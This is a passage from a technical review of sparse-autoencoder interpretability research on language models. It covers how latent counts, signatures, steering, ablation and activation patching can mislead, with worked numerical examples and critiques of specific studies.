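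One latent at layer 9 shows why density and strength should be reported separately. It was active in 7.7% of Assistant samples and in 91–100% of samples for each persona. When active, its average strength was 52 for the Assistant and 55–70 for the personas, so the main difference was how often it was active. Its average over all samples was 3.9 for the Assistant and 52–69 for the personas, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a large difference in strength.

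Which latents were active depended on the user's message as well as the instruction. A related latent was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples overall, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. This is another reason to pair each instruction with the same user messages.

### Thinking before answering

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solving maths problems in two modes, one where it wrote out its reasoning before answering and one where it went directly to the solution. They trained a separate top-k SAE with 65,536 latents for each mode, then compared the 20 latents with the highest total strength in each.

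| Strength of the top 20 latents | Thinking | Direct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | about 9.0 | about 11.7 |
| Maximum | about 75 | about 60 |
| Standard deviation | about 19 | about 17.5 |

They describe thinking as a "sparse" mode with a few intense latents, and direct answering as more diffuse. The experiment can't show that one mode uses fewer latents than the other, because both SAEs ended training with k = 20. It also can't measure how much the signatures overlap, because latent 4416 in one SAE has no connection to latent 4416 in the other.

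Even the strengths are hard to compare across two dictionaries, because one SAE might represent an activation such as (3, 4) with a single strong latent where the other uses two weaker ones. A single JumpReLU SAE trained on text from both modes would be a much better test, because its counts and signatures would be comparable between modes.

Comparisons within one mode are more reliable because they use the same SAE. The strongest thinking latent had nearly the same strength on easy, medium and hard problems (75.2, 72.8 and 73.9), but this is weak evidence about the other latents.

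The researchers suggest that this latent monitors the model's reasoning, since it is active on phrases such as "let's see" and "isn't working", but it may only be responding to the words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested latents that seemed linked to reasoning. It found that individual words or short stretches of text explained the vast majority of them, and it found no genuine reasoning features. The next section discusses broader doubts about whether latents match a model's own features.

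### One list for a whole response

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train an SAE to reconstruct the mean activation over one turn of a conversation (a single message from the user or the model), which avoids taking a union of features across tokens. They use Qwen 2.5 7B and a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 128. Their turns average about 170 tokens, so an SAE applied to each token separately would produce more than 21,000 latent activations per turn. The turn-averaged SAE produces about 128, regardless of the turn's length.

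Averaging removes much of the detail that changes from token to token and keeps properties that persist, such as topic and tone. In one example, the model answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (the correct answer is 88). The top turn-averaged latents included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits, while the top latents from the per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic but not the mistake.

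Der and colleagues had one language model describe the latents and another judge the descriptions for 2,000 turns. Given the descriptions for one turn, the judge picked the right text from among ten candidates 95% of the time with per-token latents and 74% of the time with turn-averaged ones. But when asked which list better covered the turn's general characteristics, it chose the turn-averaged list 80% of the time. Per-token latents seem to be better at capturing distinctive details, and turn-averaged latents at summarising the whole turn.

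The second result depends somewhat on the judge. In one of four setups, the judge's preference for turn-averaged latents disappeared. A numerical comparison of the descriptions, done without a judge, also slightly favoured turn-averaged latents.

A turn-averaged SAE can't show that one response needed more latents than another, because k still sets the average number of active latents. It can also miss brief events. If a direction has a strength of 10 on one token of a 200-token turn and zero elsewhere, it contributes only 0.05 to the average. The average also may not resemble any activation the model computed. The per-token SAE had a relative error of 0.355 on averages, compared with 0.162 on single tokens.

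### What text alone can activate

The studies so far record which latents are active on existing texts. Other texts might activate a latent in unexpected ways or much more strongly. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) searched for such texts, using 205 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Their main method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, starts from a piece of text and estimates which token changes would make the chosen latent more active. It tries the most promising changes, keeps the best ones and repeats. A penalty for improbable text makes gibberish less likely. They also tested a version in which a second model periodically rewrites the less important words to make the text more natural.

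For 97% of latents, this improved version of the search found text that activated the latent more strongly than the strongest examples from a large collection of ordinary text. The standard version did so for 95%, and GPT-4o for only 17%, even though it was given those examples and a description of the latent. For one latent, the strongest ordinary examples mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people from the past activated it more strongly. The highest activation in a sample of text is therefore a poor estimate of how strongly a prompt can activate a latent.

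The winning texts could be unnatural. The researchers accepted texts with an average prediction loss between 3 and 9, a range they based on human writing. At a loss of 9, the model assigns a typical next token a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

Graham and colleagues also left out latents that were active on less than 0.001% of tokens, so every latent they tested was already known to respond to some text. They showed that prompts can activate these latents unusually strongly, but not that a suitable prompt exists for every latent in a dictionary. They searched for prompts that activate one latent at a time, and many combinations might be impossible to activate with any text, even if each latent is easy to activate alone.

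## Whether the listed features are the model's own

A list of active latents describes a model only if the latents match features that the model represents. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check against, but researchers can test whether latents behave as true features should. For example, a second SAE should find the same latents, and a latent should be active whenever the thing it stands for is present. Latents often fail these tests, and some researchers now prefer to study the model's own neurons.

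### Two SAEs, two lists

SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings learn different dictionaries if their random starting weights differ. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared pairs of dictionaries and counted a latent as shared if its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). In five of the ten models they studied, only 47–63% of latents were shared with a second run. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who earlier found that about 30% were shared for Llama 3 8B.

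Even these matches can be loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. But the dictionaries are more alike than one would conclude from the percentages. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study in which Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces spanned by the latents largely recur between runs. The latents that recur also carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next word. A researcher who compares prompts could therefore train several SAEs and use only the latents that appear in all of them.

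### Splitting and absorption

The list also depends on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes the number of features as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. Broad and narrow versions can also coexist. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports 114 latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B that raise or lower the scores of words starting with a particular character. One of the latents for "c" is active on 14% of tokens, and a narrower one for "cu" on 0.6%.

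Splitting can change a comparison between prompts even though the model's activations stay the same. Suppose one prompt is about poodles and another is about beagles. A small dictionary might have a single latent for dogs, active under both prompts. A larger one might have a separate latent for each breed, so the two signatures would share no dog-related latent.

*Absorption* is a related problem, in which a general latent stays off because a more specific one is on. Suppose a model represents "bird" along (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes penguins from other birds along (0, 1). A robin's activation is then (1, 0) and a penguin's is (1, 1). A faithful dictionary would use two latents for the penguin, with a total strength of 2. But an SAE can lower its penalty by learning a diagonal penguin latent that reconstructs (1, 1) by itself with a strength of about 1.4. The encoder for the bird latent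 can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for robins and 0 for penguins.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but the bird latent is now off for penguins. A researcher comparing the two prompts might conclude that the model had stopped representing birds, although the first coordinate is 1 for both animals.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* cites a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, for the finding that latents are not atomic, meaning that some break down into others. The penguin latent, for example, combines "bird" with something else. This means latents are not the model's basic units. Without basic units, there is no correct dictionary size, and the number of active features depends on the dictionary used.

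### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly, and anything it misses can't appear in a signature. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 finding by Engels and colleagues that much of an SAE's error is linearly predictable from the original activation, so the error is not just random noise.

The penalty may explain part of that. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 4), it reduced the latent's strength from 5 to 4.5. This leaves an error of (0.3, 0.4), which is exactly a tenth of the activation, so the activation predicts it perfectly. But the error could also contain features that the dictionary lacks, or properties that don't lie along single directions, such as days of the week arranged on a circle.

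The unexplained variance matters for comparisons because it can differ between prompts. If the latents account for 90% of the variance under one prompt and 75% under another, a count of active latents will be less complete for the second prompt. The missing variance could also be more important than its size suggests, as the small word-linked part was in the Claude experiment.

### How one adjective changes the list

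A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "yellow shovel" should include all the features for "shovel", plus something for yellow. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested this on 200 series of phrases in which a noun gained up to five compatible adjectives. Each phrase appeared in a sentence of the form "This is a yellow shovel." The researchers recorded the signature only at the noun, where attention can bring in information from the adjectives before it. They tested five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

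Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's latents. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth, though the first adjective usually had the largest effect. If a noun starts with 50 active latents, loses 20 and gains 20 others, the Jaccard index between the two sets is 30/70, or 0.43. A new instruction that lowers the index to 0.43 could therefore have no more effect than adding an adjective.

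SAEs can pass this test under artificial conditions. The researchers trained SAEs on activations they built from known directions. When two features were present together, the signature was usually close to the union of the two separate signatures, scoring between 0.8 and 1 for all but the narrowest SAEs. A top-k SAE can't pass in general, because each new latent has to displace an old one. The SAEs for GPT-2 have this limit, but latents also disappeared in the other models, whose SAEs don't have it.

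#### Were the lost latents active earlier?

A lost latent might have been active in an earlier layer and disappeared once it was no longer needed at that position. To check, the researchers took the SAE for the layer where the loss occurred and applied it to the activations from all earlier layers. In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active earlier. The share was lower for latents lost in early or late layers. The figure was about 40% at all layers in Llama and about 80% in Mistral. In the Gemma models, the earlier activity was usually at the noun itself.

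The evidence doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the model still uses a large fraction of the lost latents. An SAE may be inaccurate on activations from layers it was not trained on. Even if a latent was active earlier, the model's output may not have depended on it. Many lost latents also never appeared in an earlier layer, so the researchers' explanation doesn't cover them.

The researchers also looked at each lost latent's score before the SAE applied its threshold. A clearly negative score would suggest that something in the activation was opposing the latent, while a score near zero would suggest that the activation no longer extended far in the latent's direction. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had a score near zero at the noun, and few had a clearly negative one.

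However, "near zero" included any score just below the latent's threshold. Some losses may therefore be small declines that crossed the threshold, in which case the on/off count would exaggerate the change. Results also differed in other models. In Mistral, almost all of these latents had clearly negative scores. In GPT-2, neither the near-zero group nor the clearly negative group was large, so many of the latents probably had clearly positive scores and were off only because k others (for example, 32 or 64) scored higher.

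#### Why absorption and interference are not enough

Absorption could explain the losses if, for example, a latent for yellow tools replaced a latent for tools. The SAEs for the Gemma models were *Matryoshka* SAEs, which reduce absorption. During training, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct activations on its own, so its latents must be general enough to cover specific cases too. These SAEs still lost latents in much the same way as the others. This is evidence against absorption as the main cause, but the other types of SAE were trained on different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SAE type.

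Interference is another possible explanation, since latents' directions overlap and adding one concept can lower another's score. The researchers simulated it by adding random combinations of latents' directions, scaled to the activation's length, to the noun's activation. When they added only positive amounts, some layers of the Gemma models lost about as many latents as with real adjectives. But the simulated losses were mainly in early and middle layers, while the real ones tended to increase with depth. In the other three models, the simulation switched off many latents even with negative amounts, although real adjectives had about the same effect as in Gemma. Interference probably contributes to the losses, but it doesn't explain how they vary across layers and models.

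Some of the lost latents may have responded to the noun's grammatical position rather than its meaning. "Shovel" straight after "a" is in a different position from "shovel" after "yellow". This explanation would fit the finding that the first adjective has the largest effect. One way to test it is to check whether the same latents switch off for unrelated nouns.

### Latents that respond to phrases

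Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by comparing text that shows the behaviour with text that doesn't, then picking the latents whose activity differs most between the two. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested whether this method works for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers chose the 100 latents that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary text. For each latent, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into the ordinary text.

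Between 45% and 90% of the chosen latents became more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, and the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and kept the strongest result for each latent. In the 14 main combinations, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect (an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations).

The researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, Gemini generated a hypothesis about what it responded to, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text so that it would not activate. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed.

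This was a demanding test, and it would help to know how many latents for uncontroversial topics, such as dogs or the French language, would pass it. The researchers also say that reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case their method would miss it.

They suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours such phrases. Suppose reasoning adds a component of length 3 along one direction for a recurring word such as "wait", plus another component of length 3 that varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions. Each coordinate of the second component is typically about 0.3 in size. With λ = 1 and all directions at right angles, the penalty shrinks every coordinate by 0.5 and sets any smaller than 0.5 to zero. The word's coordinate only falls from 3 to 2.5, but about 90% of the others become zero, and on average only about 3% of the second component's squared length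 survives. The latents would then show the word clearly and almost none of the second component.

Differences in wording are a serious problem for comparing contexts. A model told to think step by step writes "wait" and "let's see" more often, which would change its signatures even if nothing else were different. An instruction to answer formally could have a similar effect through words such as "therefore". Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing signatures only at tokens that both conditions share. They can also insert words typical of one condition into the other and ignore any latents that respond.

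### Latents that are active almost everywhere

SAEs are supposed to use only a few latents per token, each representing something fairly specific, yet some latents are active on 10–50% of tokens. Many researchers have suspected that these *dense* latents are a by-product of training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for instance, tried to remove them by adding a penalty.

Sun and colleagues argue that many dense latents are real features. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. So the dense latents reflect something in the activations rather than a flaw in the training method.

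They also worked out what some dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to nearly every prediction. Others are active on nouns, verbs and other content words, and others influence how certain the model is about the next word. It makes sense for a latent to be active often if the model often needs the information it represents.

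Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because a latent's strength can't be negative and the SAE needs a separate latent for each direction. One of the two can be active on almost any token, which inflates the count in a signature and can also inflate the overlap between unrelated prompts.

Some pairs seem to change meaning from text to text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along 11 such pairs and asked another model to judge which of the pair's two topics the result resembled. The judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. For these latents, the same entry in two signatures may therefore represent different things.

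Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Their retraining experiment shows that the activations contain dense directions, but it does not show that each dense latent corresponds to one feature. Reporting dense latents separately therefore seems better than deleting them or counting them with the rest.

### Very large activations

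In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. These *massive activations* cause other tokens to attend to the tokens that have them, and they depend little on the text's topic. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations caused a single direction to account for 70–99.9% of the variance.

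A direction that holds most of the variance affects dimension estimates as well as SAEs. One direction held 97% of the variance in GPT-2, so the participation ratio of those activations cannot exceed 1/0.97², or about 1.06, however many other directions are occupied. Leaving out the first token reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Massive activations can also make an SAE look far more accurate than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If one direction holds 99.9% of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, an error of 0.03% of the total variance is about 30% of the variance in the other directions.

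Dominant directions also make some latents arbitrary. Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0) and an activation is (8, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with a strength of 8. Two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also reconstruct it, each with a strength of 5, because their second coordinates cancel. A top-k SAE has no penalty on total strength, so its training objective doesn't favor the single latent. Many other combinations work equally well, and each training run produces a different one.

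Removing one latent from such a pair can do a lot of damage because it leaves an uncancelled 3 in the second coordinate, so these latents look very important in ablation tests. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in SAEs for three of the models had directions at least slightly aligned with the dominant one. Signatures at those tokens probably contain very little information about the text.

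Delisle and Tan fixed most of this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A small penalty on total strength had a similar effect in GPT-2. But the share of all latents with a match stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations are not the main reason that SAEs differ between runs.

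How much this matters for earlier results depends on the SAE. In several widely used public collections, including the original Gemma Scope, the error outside the dominant direction was only 2–5% larger than the overall error. It was about twice as large in Gemma Scope 2, which provided the Gemma SAEs for the adjective experiment.

The results are compatible with Sun and colleagues' view of dense latents. They found a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B that reconstructs most of the direction with the largest variance. That direction is a real property of the model, but the set of latents an SAE uses to represent a real direction can still be arbitrary.

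### Counting neurons instead

Several of these problems don't apply to neurons. Every researcher who studies a model gets the same list of neurons, and the neurons in each MLP together reproduce its output exactly. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change their activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

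Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers also believed that a model's computations involve far more neurons than SAE latents, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this is not true for at least one standard task.

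In that task, Llama 3.1 8B has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, for example after "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons or latents that would preserve the choice when they replaced all the others with their averages. About 200 neurons preserved it almost perfectly, which is comparable to the number of SAE latents required. Earlier comparisons had used the output that an MLP adds to the stream after mixing its neurons together, an approach that needs about 100 times as many units. A better method for ranking neurons closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents.

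The model may still use more than 200 neurons on such a sentence, because the averages preserve whatever the test sentences have in common and the test covers only a choice between two verbs. inneratom-ai found that even the smallest Gemma 3 model needs thousands of neurons per token on ordinary text.

Neurons may also be easier to interpret than researchers thought. Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and part of it comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early model were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary design improvements, with model size and training data unchanged.

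Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make layers easier to compare than they are with SAEs trained separately on each one.

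A neuron count leaves out whatever attention contributes. It also depends on a chosen cutoff, because few neurons in current models are at exactly zero. Ranking neurons by activation alone can mislead, because a neuron with a small activation and a long output vector may contribute more than one with a large activation and a short vector. If 50 neurons add nearly the same vector, they count as 50 even though they may represent only one feature. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the recent findings apply to models whose designs are secret.

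Researchers are unlikely to have a complete list of a model's features soon, from which they could count the active ones. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now prioritises work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 18 months. The team also changed its priorities because of a growing need to investigate and monitor unwanted behaviour in current models.

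## What steering and ablation show about the directions a model uses

A latent or neuron can be active without affecting the model's answer. To find out which directions do affect it, researchers change an activation while the model runs and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. They can do this in several ways, each of which tests something different. The results also depend on how large the change is and how many directions they change at once.

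### Adding, removing and patching

The table shows each operation applied to the activation h = (3, 4) along the direction v = (1, 0). The vector v has length 1, so the activation's position along it is h · v = 3.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering with a dose c of 2 | h + cv | (5, 4) | Can a change along v alter the output? |
| Ablation to zero | h − (h · v)v | (0, 4) | Does the output depend on the component along v? |
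| Ablation to an average m of 2.5 | h + (m − h · v)v | (2.5, 4) | Does it depend on how this input differs from the average along v? |
| Patching from another prompt's activation, g = (−1, 7) | h + (g · v − h · v)v | (−1, 4) | Does the difference between the two prompts along v alter the output? |

Ablation tests whether a model uses a direction in a given context, and steering tests whether the direction is reachable, meaning that a push along it can change the output. Ablation is steering with a push chosen to bring the position along the direction to zero or to the average, so every used direction is reachable. However, a large enough push might make a model answer in French even if nothing along that direction affected its original answer. Researchers have used steering to change topics, writing style and, as the next section describes, decisions, but these results don't show that the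 model was using those directions beforehand.

### How to count used directions

One way to count the directions a model uses is to ablate each direction in a list and count how many ablations change the output by more than some threshold. The count depends on which directions are in the list. For example, suppose the output is just the first coordinate of the activation (3, 4). Ablating the two axes in turn gives a count of one, while ablating the two diagonals in turn gives two, because the first coordinate changes from 3 to −0.5 for one diagonal and to 3.5 for the other.

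The *Jacobian* can be used to find the directions that affect a model's outputs without a list of directions to test. It is a matrix that gives the change in each output per small change in each coordinate. Its singular value decomposition finds the direction in which a small push changes the outputs most, then the most sensitive direction at right angles to it, and so on. The singular values are the sizes of those changes per unit of push. If a space has three coordinates, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the outputs are 3h₁ and h₂, the singular values are 3, 1 and 0, so the outputs are sensitive to two directions. Rotating the space leaves the singular values unchanged.

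The number of directions the Jacobian gives for an input can't exceed the number of outputs measured. If a researcher measures only the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No", the Jacobian has a single row and gives at most one direction per input, however many features the model combined to reach its answer.

The Jacobian also measures whether a small change along a direction would affect the output, even if the model isn't using that direction. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the output depends on coordinates 1, 3 and 4, so the count would be three even though coordinate 4 is always zero. Multiplying each column of the Jacobian by the standard deviation of that coordinate corrects for this. The count then drops to one, because only coordinate 1 both varies and affects the output. Ablation to the average gives the same count.

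### Directions that back each other up

Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and the activation is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Removing either direction alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays the same, but removing both reduces it to 0. Ablating one direction at a time would therefore identify no used directions, even though the output depends entirely on these two. The Jacobian would not identify any either, because the sum is well above the cap and small changes have no effect.

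Adding up the effects of removing each direction separately can also overstate the effect of removing both. If the output is h₁ × h₂, removing either direction reduces it from 1 to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2, but removing both reduces the output by only 1.

Testing directions in groups would reveal both problems, but the number of groups grows quickly. For 50 active latents, there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

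Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much researchers can miss by patching one component at a time. They considered components that feed each other through weighted sums, and possible explanations of the output that include products of up to three component values. Single patches miss 30% of the dimensions of this space of explanations when there are two components, and 71% when there are five. In runs on three real models, single patches revealed some of the predicted interaction, but patching two components together usually made it more than ten times as visible.

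Interactions between attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, can be small. Kadu and colleagues tested two groups of heads in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by only 2.6% of that effect's typical size.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes three latents in Qwen3-1.7B that may back each other up. They appeared to represent philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Steering along any one of them with a dose of −500 left instructions for making soup or changing a tyre intact. Applying that dose to all three at once sometimes produced text that kept a recipe's format but contained placeholders such as "Vc. 100+". A strict detector flagged this pattern in 7 of 72 responses. Five other sets of three latents, matched for size and overlap, damaged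 the text in other ways but never produced the pattern in 360 responses.

This is weaker evidence of backup than it first appears, because the joint push was almost twice as large as each single push. When the researchers doubled the push on one latent, the detector flagged 1 of 90 responses, and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap slightly. They also subtracted a fixed amount instead of stopping at zero, so the push could take a latent that was inactive on a soup recipe well below its normal range. The experiment is better evidence that the three directions can jointly disrupt recipes than that the model normally uses them to write recipes.

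### Why small and large pushes give different answers

Gradually replacing one prompt's activation with another's, by mixing the two in changing proportions, can change GPT-2 Large's output unevenly. For some pairs of prompts, the output barely changes during most of the replacement, then switches abruptly from resembling the first prompt's output to resembling the second's. The stretches with little change are called *activation plateaus*. For other pairs, the output changes more steadily.

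The plateaus seem to come mainly from the MLPs, because they disappear when researchers hold the MLPs' outputs constant. They also get flatter with each layer. Suppose *t* is the position along the path, from 0 to 1, and each layer changes it to 3t² − 2t³. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer and 0.04 after three, while a point at 0.7 moves to 0.96 after three. The layers shrink a small move away from either end but amplify one that crosses the middle.

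A small push along a direction can have no visible effect even when a large push along it changes the answer completely. The Jacobian would miss such a direction too, because it is close to zero where the output is nearly flat. Both the Jacobian and small pushes measure how sensitive the model is near its normal activation, while large pushes test how it would behave elsewhere.

Stronger steering can also produce a different behaviour instead of more of the same one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked Qwen questions such as whether it was sentient while steering along the latent for AI disclaimers. Activations at the steered layer had an average length of about 1,577.

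| Dose | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses containing an AI disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction along the latent reduced disclaimers. At +500, the model often described itself as contemplative instead, but only 12 of 96 responses were free of repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of responses and raised the share written in the voice of a collective "we" from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed about as varied as normal. The examples that activate a latent may therefore show only part of what steering along its direction does.

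### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can produce an activation that no prompt would produce, even if it only sets coordinates to normal values. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

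Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that patching coordinates in enough combinations produces activations outside the region they normally occupy, for almost any shape of that region. They also found that three common methods, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, shifted activations away from their usual distribution in real models.

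The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a route through the model that ordinary text never activates, because the model can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

### The subspace illusion

The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is one way this can happen. In the four-dimensional example, patching along the diagonal between coordinates 2 and 4 changed the dormant coordinate 4 from 0 to 1. Patching along the other diagonal would change it from 0 to −1. If you patch both coordinates completely, the two changes cancel, so patching part of the activation appears to have an effect that patching all of it does not.

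They found this pattern in GPT-2 with sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase such as "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should answer "Mary". They patched in activations from a sentence with the first two names in the opposite order. Patching along one learned direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching all the MLP's neurons made the preference slightly stronger (a reduction of −8%). When they removed the part of the learned direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

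Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and argue that the check can reject sound directions. Makelov and colleagues had used a toy network in which an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third coordinate clearly carries the signal. When the input is 1, patching in this coordinate's value from an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. However, the output ignores part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the third coordinate fails the check.

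Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7% shift in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. In the experiments on factual recall, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might not work for other pairs.

The reply shows that the check is unreliable, but the comparison with the whole MLP is still a good reason for suspicion. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that for small changes, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. If that held exactly in the GPT-2 experiment, the rest of the MLP would have an effect of about −55%, more than cancelling the learned direction's effect.

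The paper also explains why researchers keep finding such directions. *Distributed alignment search*, the method behind the 46.7% result, trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer, and its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a movie review and had to describe the movie as "great" or "terrible". Patching along the learned direction just before the output moved the model's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Training directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. Researchers should therefore always compare a learned direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation.

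Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream to reduce the risk of an illusion. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses nearly independent subspaces, so values from different prompts should combine without producing unusual activations. Independence is probably the better protection, because *Whose Effect Is It?* found excess effects in most of the residual stream locations it tested.

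Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect interventions that succeed through hidden routes. They gave four language models hidden routes that were inactive on ordinary test prompts, then recorded which interventions depended on them. The distance between an altered activation and normal ones was a poor indicator of this dependence. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a hidden route often produced activations closer to normal than those that succeeded without one. Distributed alignment search was especially likely to find these routes, which accounted for 81–100% of its successes on that task in most versions of the experiment.

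The problem looked much rarer in unmodified models. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the values they normally take when the model gives the same answer, and checked whether the intervention still worked. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on values outside that range. The figure was about 30% for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the signal. These figures could be too low because the check often misses routes that use normal values in unusual combinations.

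### Are active latents used?

Two active latents can appear to represent the same thing even though the model uses only one of them. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two latents for green that were both active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. But when the question asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue. Whether the model uses a latent therefore depends on the prompt, even if the latent's label seems to fit both prompts.

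Goel and colleagues found that a latent's connections to later latents help predict whether it will change a model's answer. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar latents and asked it to find the one in each group that changed the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with standard descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see the connections. The researchers chose groups with exactly one effective latent, so the results don't show what share of active latents a model uses.

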